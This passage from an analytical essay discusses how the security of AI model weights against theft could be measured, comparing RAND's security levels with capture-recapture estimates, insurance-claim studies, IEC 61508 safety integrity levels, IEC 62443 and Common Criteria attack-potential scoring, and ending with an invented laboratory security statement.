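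Evaluators can sometimes estimate how many attack routes remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations, marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose two red teams search a system separately. The first finds ten routes and the second finds eight, four of which the first team also found. If the second team's eight are typical, the first team has found about half of all the routes, so there are about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about six undiscovered.

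The eight probably aren't typical. Both teams will tend to find the easy routes and miss the hard ones, so the true number is likely to be higher than 20. The estimate also doesn't show how much effort an attacker would need to use the missing routes. A route that is hard for testers to think of can still be very easy to use, such as a cleaner's badge that opens the server room.

*Measuring Security*, by Stolfo, Bellovin and Evans, argues that the fundamental difficulty with any security metric is the need for assumptions and abstractions, since a metric is meant to reduce a complex system to one number. A security analyst who simplifies a network may leave out the one detail that an attacker uses, whereas an engineer who simplifies a bridge loses some accuracy.

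### Bellovin's argument from brittleness

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in 2006 that software is too brittle for its security to be measurable. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, reported the debate at the MetriCon 1.0 workshop. Bellovin starts from the premise that any software, including security software, may contain an unknown flaw. One well-aimed attack can then defeat a defence completely, whereas steel would only bend. Adding layers doesn't help much, because the attacker can break them one at a time and each takes little effort to break.

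A thief who faces two three-digit combination locks needs at most 1,000 tries for each, or 2,000 in total. A single six-digit lock takes up to a million tries. The number of digits is the same, but with separate locks the thief can tell when the first three are right. Bellovin thinks most layered defences resemble the separate locks, especially when an attacker can buy a copy of the system and test each layer at home.

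RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer cost $10,000 to break and the costs added up, breaking all eight would cost $80,000, well within a criminal syndicate's budget. To measure the strength of such a system, a company would need layers whose difficulty multiplies, or at least layers that each have an assured strength, and Bellovin knew of no way to build either.

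Alarms can restore some of the multiplication of probabilities across layers. If an intruder has a 70% chance of passing each of eight layers unnoticed, the chance of passing all eight unnoticed is only 5.8%, provided the alarms fail independently. Bellovin considered a version in which each layer detects and repairs damage, but the repair has to finish before the attacker gets through the next layer. A program that attacks every layer within seconds would probably get through before the repairs finished.

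Bellovin accepted that people could estimate the probability of a flaw, for example from how much code an attacker can reach and how carefully someone has checked it. But such estimates give an odd relationship between an attacker's budget and the probability of compromise. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers know of a flaw that lets them steal the weights for $10,000, and that the theft would otherwise cost $50 million. The probability of compromise is then 10% at every budget from $10,000 to just under $50 million, so an amateur with $10,000 has the same chance as a state operation with $10 million.

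When somebody publishes the flaw, that probability rises from 10% to nearly 100%, even though the system hasn't changed. Bellovin's argument therefore allows for a probability of compromise, but that probability reflects what attackers know as much as how strong the system is.

### Herley's asymmetry

Although one theft proves that a system was insecure, a period without thefts can't prove that a system is secure, because a theft may not have happened yet. Herley shows that, as a result, no observation can refute the claim that a measure on a list of recommendations is necessary. For example, refuting the claim that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure would require showing that some shorter password is secure. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that doesn't show the password was secure, so it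 doesn't refute the claim.

A newly discovered attack is a reason to add a defence to a list of security measures. But a company that goes without a defence and isn't robbed may just have been lucky, so its experience doesn't justify removing that defence from the list. New information can therefore only lengthen the list, and nobody will find out which of the measures on it are a waste of money.

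This applies to RAND's benchmarks, which estimate the minimum a system at each level would need. If a company with only three independent layers kept its weights safe from a state for ten years, that would not show that the fourth was unnecessary. A claim that the SL4 measures are enough is easier to test, because each successful OC4 operation against a system with all of them would be evidence against it.

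Herley's argument depends on claims having no deadline. The claim that someone will steal a model's weights can never turn out false unless it has a deadline, such as the end of 2027. Each year without a theft is also evidence about the yearly chance of theft. If one analyst puts that chance at 10% and another puts it at 50%, a year without a theft favours the first estimate by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to 1. Ten such years favour it by more than 350 to 1, assuming that the attackers and the defences stay the same, which is unlikely over ten years.

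Claims that a measure merely improves security are also hard to disprove. If companies with and without the measure suffer equally from attacks, a supporter can reply that the measure is a backup that wasn't needed, that attackers took an easier route, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show. If one user in a million falls victim each year, researchers would have to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference.

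Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a security measure should make a visible difference. The claim that an outflow limit improves security is hard to refute. A more specific claim is that the limit will keep an intruder who can already read the weights from copying 2 terabytes within a day, which is easy to test by giving a red team access to a dummy file. The conditions have to be definite, because if a claim concerns "a sufficiently motivated attacker", its supporters can always respond to a failed attack by saying that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

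### Undetected theft

Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. Most victims of fraud eventually notice that money is missing, but a company whose weights have been copied still has them. The thief can run the model in secret, and has good reason to do so if it is a state.

Undetected thefts greatly weaken the evidence from quiet years. If the company would notice only one theft in ten, 95% of years would look quiet at a 50% yearly chance of theft, and 99% would at a 10% chance. Ten quiet years would then favour the 10% estimate over the 50% estimate by only 1.5 to 1, compared with 350 to 1 if the company noticed every theft.

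Missing data can also reverse a comparison. Suppose company A suffers 10 intrusions and notices 9, while company B suffers 30 and notices 6. B's record looks better, although B had three times as many intrusions and missed most of them. A company that improves its monitoring may report more incidents the following year and appear to have become less secure.

The gap is probably widest for state attacks, most of which never become public, according to many of RAND's experts. Companies can learn something by planting dummy weights and checking whether anyone accesses them, or by putting hidden marks in the real ones. But a mark identifies a stolen model only if someone outside the thief's organisation examines it.

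### Evidence from insurance claims

The strongest evidence against these arguments comes from ordinary companies, where break-ins are common and insurers pay for many of them. An insurer can ask thousands of customers which protections they have and see which customers later make claims. This method doesn't require a list of every possible attack, and the claims result from real attacks.

The comparison has to account for who gets attacked. In this invented example, a security measure halves the number of claims among both banks and shops, but banks face ten times the risk and adopt the measure more often:

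| | Firms with the measure | Claims | Firms without it | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Shops | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| All firms | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) |

Firms with the measure have more than twice the overall rate of claims, so a careless analyst would conclude that the measure does harm. *SoK*, a 2021 review by Woods and Böhme, shows that real studies have produced such results, including some in which installing updates was associated with more break-ins. Once researchers account for threat (who is attacking) and exposure (how much there is to attack), a company's security does help explain how often attackers succeed, especially when a study measures security in several ways. But the review found that research had not yet established which particular measures reduce harm.

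Three years later, Woods and Seymour gave a partial answer, mainly because they included industry studies. They compared 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities. The most effective step was reducing the attack surface, which is the parts of a network that an attacker can reach. The second most effective was installing security updates quickly. In one insurer's data, companies that used software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

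These results show that some aspects of security can be measured, but some of the measurements explain little. Among web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed accounted for 71% of the variation in abuse, and adding dozens of security indicators accounted for only another 3%. An insurer can predict claims quite well from a company's size while knowing hardly anything about its defences.

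The evidence has other weaknesses. Most of the studies show only correlation, and companies often describe their own protections in questionnaires. Insurers and security firms produced much of the data, and they don't always publish their methods. Woods and Seymour both hold positions at Coalition, an insurer whose figures they use. Still, the security measures that did best are mostly things an IT department can do for itself, so the results are less likely to be just advertising.

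Rankings of security measures can also change quickly. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan ranked eleven measures and put multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) last. Risk Academy's *Incident response, MFA, and EDR rank as top controls* reports that Marsh McLennan's next study, about two years later, put it near the top. According to Note's *Cybersecurity signals*, that study again compared companies' own answers with claims. Attackers may have changed, companies may have learned to use the measure properly, or one of the rankings may be unreliable.

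Even the meaning of the scores is uncertain. The 2023 study gave "hardening", or locking down computers' settings, a score of 5.58. Woods and Seymour take this to mean that companies that hardened their computers were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. StrategicRisk's *New analysis reveals which cybersecurity controls are most effective* calls the same figure a "signal strength" that analysts calculated from a correlation. A figure calculated that way isn't necessarily a ratio of probabilities.

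### From ordinary firms to one laboratory

Insurance data are useful because insurers have so many policyholders. One insurer in Woods and Seymour's review had a claims frequency of 0.12%. If that is a yearly rate, 100,000 companies would make about 120 claims a year, enough to compare companies that use different kinds of email server. Ten AI developers with the same rate would together average about one claim every 83 years.

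Companies could pool data on their security incidents and losses. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, proposes cryptographic methods that let a group of firms calculate its combined risk without any firm revealing its own data. This removes one reason for secrecy, but the pooled data would still omit thefts that nobody noticed, and there are very few leading AI developers to contribute.

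The attackers differ too. Criminals who would take money from any company often avoid a well-protected one and rob another, so a modest improvement in security may prevent many claims. A state that wants one laboratory's weights has no other target unless a rival has a comparable model. Research on Google accounts gives some idea of the difference. Requiring users to confirm a login on their own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with deceptive emails but 76% of targeted attacks. The measure therefore failed four times as often against targeted attacks, and few of the attackers behind them would have had the resources of an OC4 operation.

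At MetriCon, Andrew Jaquith argued against Bellovin that people should at least "get started measuring something", though he accepted that measurements would eventually need models to explain them. This is good advice for an AI company about partial measures, such as how fast it installs updates, how many services outsiders can reach and how often its staff catch a mock intruder. A bad result is a warning whoever the attacker is, but a good result is much less informative because the data linking these measures to fewer break-ins come mostly from firms that no state was trying to steal from.

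### Why keys and safes can have ratings

Cryptographers can rate a key, and laboratories can rate a safe, without counting real thefts, so undetected thefts do not affect the ratings. This is possible because the ratings cover a bounded set of attacks, testers can repeat the trials, and attackers' abilities change slowly enough for the results to stay useful.

A safe's rating covers the tools and methods in the standard, and testers can repeat an attack on another safe of the same model. If burglars get better drills, the laboratory can run the test again with those drills. The main attack on a cipher is a search through the keys, and experts anywhere can look for shortcuts on their own copies. Cryptographers can make keys long enough to leave a wide margin for faster computers.

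Neither rating is a good measure of protection against attacks outside its bounds. Herley and van Oorschot point out that a 128-bit key is no better than a 64-bit one against a thief who copies the key. Even a mathematical proof has this limit. Researchers broke a variant of SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, after others had proved it secure. The proof had left out the different ways real programs report errors, and the researchers used those differences to recover small pieces of the secret text.

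Some parts of weight protection meet the conditions much better than others:

| Part | Bounded set of attacks? | Repeatable trials? | Slowly changing attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights, if the key stays secret | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Outflow limit, if nobody can switch it off | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though thieves may learn to compress the weights further |
| Software on the servers that use the weights | No | Yes, on a copy | No, as AI models now improve within months |
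| Staff who can copy the weights | No | Hardly, since testers can't make real threats | Unclear |

A company could publish how long an attacker would need to search for its encryption key and how long it would take to copy the model weights under its outflow limit, and outsiders could check both figures. But the figures hold only if the key stays secret and the limit stays on. That depends on the servers' software and on the staff, and nobody has a comparable rating for either.

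## The case for levels, and levels tied to measured quantities

Critics of RAND's security levels often combine two complaints, that the scale has steps and that the steps aren't based on measurements. These complaints need separate answers, because a scale can have both steps and measurements. Ratings for safes, for example, come in steps, but each one is based on a timed attack.

### Safety integrity levels

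IEC 61508 is a standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as one that shuts a valve when tank pressure gets too high. According to Ladkin (2008), the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 1997, and the British safety regulator uses it to judge whether a system has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", as English law requires.

The standard rates systems by safety integrity level (SIL). PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives the ranges:

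| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to systems that have to act once a year or less, and the right-hand column applies to those that act more often or continuously. Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer, describes SIL 3 in the middle column as at most one dangerous failure per 1,000 demands.

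Engineers calculate the probability from how often parts fail and how often someone tests them. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the formulas. For a single valve that is quick to repair, and whose failures nobody notices until the next test, the formula reduces to:

chance of failing when needed = failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2.

Suppose the valve fails on average once in a million hours. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), the average chance that it fails when needed is 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing it every five years instead raises that chance to 0.022, which is only SIL 1.

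A second valve helps if either one can stop the flow. If the two fail independently, the chance that both have failed is about 0.00003, in the SIL 4 range. But the formula also has a term for failures with a shared cause. If 10% of failures disable both valves at once, the chance rises to about 0.0005, in the SIL 3 range, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. The same problem affects layers of computer security, but nobody has a figure for the share of failures that disable several layers at once.

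The steps in this scale lose information too, but this does little harm, because anyone who needs more detail can ask for the calculation.

The probability calculated under IEC 61508 covers only random hardware failures. For mistakes in design and software, the standard requires certain practices, such as quality control and independent checks, so even a SIL rating depends partly on a checklist. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, points out that targeted attacks don't happen at random and that the flaws they exploit are engineering mistakes. Most of the risk of weight theft therefore resembles the design and software mistakes for which IEC 61508 has no failure rate, which limits how much AI companies can borrow from the standard.

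### Industrial security levels

The same commission's security standard for industrial control systems, IEC 62443, has steps without numbers. It also has four levels, perhaps because most safety standards do, as Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, suggests. Each level names the kind of violation a system should withstand:

| Industrial level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
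| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extended resources, the same specific skills and high motivation |

PLCnext's *Security levels*, a manufacturer's guide, describes an industrial security level as a "qualitative degree of security" and compares it with a safety integrity level (SIL). The two are alike only in the role they play, because the industrial security levels specify no probability, period or budget. RAND's categories at least specify the attacker's budget.

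The industrial standard is more informative than RAND's in one respect, because it allows a separate level for each of seven requirements, including access control, confidentiality and availability. A factory might need level 4 for checking who is logging in and level 1 for keeping data secret. There are 16,384 possible combinations, and many can't be ranked against each other, since a system with levels 3 and 1 on two requirements is neither better nor worse than one with levels 1 and 3. An AI company could similarly report one level for protection against outsiders and another for protection against its own staff, which would be clearer than "just below level 3".

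A 2015 draft of one part of the standard tried to calculate the level a system needs. Users scored a threat's likelihood and its impact from 1 to 5, multiplied the scores, divided by 4, subtracted a quarter and rounded down, with a maximum of 4:

| Likelihood | Impact | Product | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote (1) | Major (4) | 4 | 0 |
| Unlikely (2) | Major (4) | 8 | 1 |
| Possible (3) | Moderate (3) | 9 | 2 |
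| Likely (4) | Major (4) | 16 | 3 |
| Likely (4) | Critical (5) | 20 | 4 |

Braband, who works on railway signalling at Siemens, objected that multiplying ordinal scores is meaningless. The draft also gave no reason for treating a product of 4 as tolerable, and it produced one number where the standard requires seven. A result of 0 would leave a system unprotected even against accidents. The formula measured how much a risk had to fall, while the rest of the standard defines levels by the attacker. Braband called the result "pseudo-quantification pretending unjustified accuracy". The draft failed its vote and the committee had to start again.

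Braband preferred a German railway guideline that starts from the attacker. Assessors score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and look up the level in a table. An attacker with medium resources and knowledge of the specific system calls for level 3. The level falls by one if the attacker would have to come to the site, could be traced, or could do only limited harm, even if more than one of these applies. The railway operator and the safety authority decide which attackers to plan for, so nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is.

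Braband argues that such estimates are unreliable because a single newly discovered flaw can change the threat immediately, and that safety authorities find subjective probabilities hard to accept. These are good reasons to leave out the probability of an attack. But how likely the defences are to hold once an attack begins still matters, and the guideline gives no figure for that either.

### Attack potential in Common Criteria

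Common Criteria, the certification scheme for security products, rates each attack by the effort it takes. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published the version for bank cards and similar chips in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). Evaluators give points for time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, access to samples, and special test samples. They score finding the attack separately from repeating it on another chip with written instructions, then add the scores.

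Thiebeauld (2015) gives a real example, in which an attacker extracts a secret key from a secure chip by statistical analysis:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
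| **Total** | **17** | **9** |

The attack scores 26 points. ENISA sorts the totals into four bands, each with a minimum score, and a chip gets no rating if an attack on it scores less than 16:

| The chip resists attackers with … potential | Minimum score |
|---|---|
| High | 31 |
| Moderate | 25 |
| Enhanced-basic | 21 |
| Basic | 16 |

If this is the easiest attack on the chip, the chip resists attackers with moderate potential. It would pass an evaluation at that level and fail one that requires resistance to attackers with high potential.

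Evaluators can measure some of the inputs, such as hours, samples and the price of equipment. According to O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, "standard" equipment costs less than €10,000 and "bespoke" equipment more than €200,000. The relative weights of the factors are conventions. An attack earns 5 points if finding it requires an expert, and also 5 if finding it takes more than a month, but nobody has shown that the expertise and the time are equally hard for an attacker to obtain. The total is therefore better grounded than the industrial levels but less so than a SIL.

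A single judgement can also change the band. If the evaluator rated the necessary knowledge "sensitive" (4 points) instead of "critical" (6), the total would fall to 24 and the chip would drop to enhanced-basic. Under the scheme, evaluators justify each value in writing, the developer can challenge a value before certification, and the certification body decides if the two sides can't agree.

Scoring the two phases separately also shows how much less effort an attack takes to repeat than to develop. Here the first attacker needs an expert and up to a month, while the next needs a proficient person and less than a day. The final rating adds the phases together, so it doesn't show this difference. But ENISA does account for techniques that become common knowledge. After a date that the certification bodies agree on, developing such a technique no longer adds points, so the same chip can score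 lower in a later evaluation.

O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at the industry body GlobalPlatform, warns that people apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for. The method concentrates on physical attacks and hardly considers attacks with several parts. In one attack on the protected area of a phone's processor, the attacker combined four software flaws. Each flaw scored 6 to 8 points for the finding phase, too few for any rating. Adding the scores gives 24 to 32 points, which could be enhanced-basic, moderate or high, but this counts the same expert and equipment four times. An AI company's network is more like the phone than a bank card, because attackers can reach it remotely, they usually need several steps, and the defenders keep patching it.

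### RAND's reasons for levels

Nevo and colleagues chose levels deliberately, noting that general security frameworks have moved away from fixed levels and now let each organisation set its own requirements. Without some other calibration, organisations reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. This may be acceptable when a company bears its own losses, but the theft of a frontier model could harm many other people. Levels also suit AI companies' safety policies, which match a model's capabilities to the attackers it needs protection from.

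These reasons support a common scale, but it could be a scale of probabilities, so the case for discrete levels needs further arguments.

One argument for levels is that they suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to train or release a model. But a yes-or-no decision needs only a cut-off, which can also be a probability, and the right cut-off depends on what is at stake. Suppose a company expects to gain $200 million from training a model, and counts only money. It should go ahead if the chance of theft is below 10% when a theft would cost $2 billion, or below 1% when a theft would cost $20 billion. A set of levels can approximate this sliding cut-off. For example, Google DeepMind recommended security ranging from roughly SL2 to SL4 for models with different capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices. Levels are good enough for such decisions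 if somebody has worked out roughly what probability each one stands for.

Coarse labels also seem appropriate when evidence is poor. An international standard on security risk warns that numbers without auditable data can create an "illusion of worth and accuracy", as quoted in Insinuator's *ERNW Rapid Risk Assessment (RRA), Some Additional Notes, Part 2* (2010). This is a good argument against a precise figure such as "17%", but it applies only weakly to a range such as "5–40%", which is as coarse as a level and states its bounds. Reporting a range is also more honest when the estimate spans a boundary between levels. If SL3 required the attacker's chance of success to be below 20%, a company with an estimate of 5–40% would have to pick a side of that boundary to report a level, whereas the range would show that it doesn't know whether it meets the requirement.

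The argument from auditing is stronger. An auditor can check whether a company stores its weights only on servers, but can't inspect a probability in the same way. Two assessors may give different probabilities for the same system. *Risk variance* (Kurowski and Schunck, 2022) cites research suggesting that the results of security risk assessments depend on personal and situational factors. RAND's interviews also support using lists, because the experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which of them contribute most to security. Anyone who turns a list of measures into a probability needs to know which contribute most.

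However, an audit establishes only that the measures exist, and a company can have them all and still be easy to steal from. The audit may also be less thorough than it looks. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) lets evaluators check a sample of the evidence in some cases, and advises them not to tell the developer in advance exactly what they will check. But the sample is meant to be representative and chosen by judgement, not at random, so a clean result doesn't provide a statistical upper bound on how much is wrong. A checklist is most convincing when a company fails it, because a missing measure, such as an insider threat programme, is a definite gap whatever anyone thinks about probabilities.

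Levels also help companies plan, because a level can include specific measures to order, such as an isolated network and a guarded data centre. A target such as giving a state "less than a 20% chance" doesn't specify what to order. Nevo and colleagues expect some SL5 measures to take years, and advise companies in a hurry to start on the slow measures for higher levels before finishing the lower ones. AI Lab Watch similarly doubts that a company could switch to SL5 in less than about two years without prohibitive expense. Nevo later proposed that the US develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily deploying them, so it could act quickly if needed.

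Builders of such a facility need a fixed list, but attackers will keep improving during construction. A data centre that meets a 2026 list in 2029 may no longer stop the operations the list was written for. The list can guide construction, but only new tests in 2029 can support a claim about how well the finished building resists attack.

### Gaming the boundaries

Any threshold gives people a reason to do just enough to meet it. The owner of the single valve can keep a SIL 2 rating by testing the valve every 27 months, which gives a failure chance of 0.0099, but would lose it by testing every 28 months, which gives 0.0102. Similarly, once a company that needs SL3 has the rating, the rating gives it no reason to reduce a syndicate's chances of success further.

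A regulator who sees 0.0099 next to "SIL 2" knows that the system barely qualifies. As a partial substitute, Common Criteria requires evaluators to report flaws that are just too hard for the relevant attackers to exploit, along with the points for each. FMV, the defence agency that certifies products in Sweden, requires this only for flaws in the next band up. The 26-point attack would therefore appear in the evaluation report of a chip that passed at the moderate level. RAND's levels have no equivalent, so a reader can't tell a company that barely meets SL3 from one that nearly meets SL4.

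Companies can also change what a level requires. Anthropic's policy required a standard called ASL-3, which was meant to protect its weights from most attackers. AI Lab Watch reports that Anthropic added a last-minute exception for insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights, and presumes it did so because it couldn't meet the old version. The name of the standard stayed the same, so anyone who read only "ASL-3" would have missed the change. Putting a version number and date on each definition would help readers notice such changes.

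A company could appear to meet some of RAND's measures by counting its protections generously. For example, SL4 requires four independent security layers, and a company with three could describe one of them as two. An assessor can test this by asking whether a single stolen password or software flaw would defeat both claimed layers.

Companies can game numbers too. A company that chooses its own test budget can pick one just below the point where attacks start to work. RAND's categories help because they fix the budgets in advance. If every company had to report the chance of theft at $10,000, $1 million and $10 million, none could choose only the budget that made its security look best.

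### A combined statement for a hypothetical laboratory

A laboratory could keep RAND's attacker categories and add the quantities that the levels leave out. Here is an invented statement:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An OC3 criminal group with ten people, $1 million and no inside help | A choice, using RAND's definition |
| Goal | A complete, usable copy of the weights | A choice |
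| Period | 12 months, with any number of attempts | A choice |
| Chance of success | 5–50% | Mostly expert judgement |
| Evidence | Six red-team attempts at $100,000 each and 30 AI runs at $1,000 each, all on a copy of the network and all unsuccessful | Records that a reviewer can check |
| Insiders | No estimate | – |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | Known |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or earlier if a new AI model succeeds in the same test | Judgement |

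This laboratory can't claim SL3. Even the most lenient official reading of "likely" requires the attacker's chance of success to be below 45%, and the estimated range goes up to 50%. SL3 also covers insiders, and there is no estimate for them. A reviewer who checked only the benchmark measures might well have awarded SL3.

The tests alone support a much weaker claim than the range suggests. Six failed red-team attempts give an upper bound of 39% on the chance that one $100,000 attempt succeeds. A group with $1 million could make ten such attempts, and if each independently had a 39% chance, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99%. To lower that figure to 50% from tests alone, the laboratory would need 44 failed attempts, at a cost of $4.4 million. Those tests would still not cover a group that spends the whole $1 million on one better attack. The AI runs give a tighter bound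 of 9.5%, but only for that model at $1,000 per attempt. Most of the reduction from "up to 99%" to "up to 50%" therefore comes from the experts, and the statement should make that clear.

The laboratory could add a few measured entries, such as that copying 2 terabytes takes at least 23 days while the outflow limit holds at 1 megabyte a second. Published results on such limits would be useful because RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about them. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Testing whether intruders can get around the limit, and recording how much legitimate work the limit delays, would give both sides evidence.

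For state attackers, the laboratory could fill in every field except the most important one, the chance of success. It can copy the description of an OC4 or OC5 operation from RAND, but any range it gave for that chance would be close to guesswork. Nevo's proposal for quarterly exercises by US intelligence and military hackers would help, since the teams would use zero-days, physical break-ins and insider credentials that commercial testers can't match. But after a year, four exercises without a success would still leave an upper bound of 53% on the chance of success. Getting below 20% would take 14 exercises without a success, or three and a half years, and the network would have changed many times by then.

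The expiry date is partly guesswork too, because nobody knows when attacks will next become much cheaper. Six months is a reasonable default for software, given how quickly AI models have improved at hacking, but the entry for an encryption key could last much longer. An event can be a better trigger than a date. For example, the laboratory could rerun its AI test whenever a stronger model comes out, and withdraw the statement if the new model reaches the weights.

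### What publication would reveal

Publishing some of these fields would help an attacker. The entry "Insiders: no estimate" suggests that recruiting an employee may be the best approach, though Anthropic has already published something similar about its own safeguards. A thief who knew the exact outflow limit could copy slowly enough to stay under it, and a list of tested routes would reveal the untested ones. If several laboratories published their ranges, a thief could also choose the weakest laboratory, although a laboratory with a good result might deter some attackers by publishing it.

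Most of the useful content can be public, because the attacker, the period, the range, the number of tests and the dates reveal little about how to break in. The routes, the settings and the testers' full report could go into a confidential annex. Chip certification already works roughly this way. ENISA publishes the points table and general outlines of attacks, but refers readers to the certification bodies for detailed descriptions. GlobalPlatform's attack experts must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and each member company can send at most two.

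A confidential annex is useful to the public only if an independent reviewer has read it and can check it against the real system. AI Lab Watch observes that a company can't simply demonstrate its security level, so its competitors will suspect it of cutting corners. Anthropic says that RAND recently assessed the company without access to its internal systems. A reviewer without that access could fill in the attacker, the goal and the period, but would have to take the evidence and the range from the company or leave them blank.
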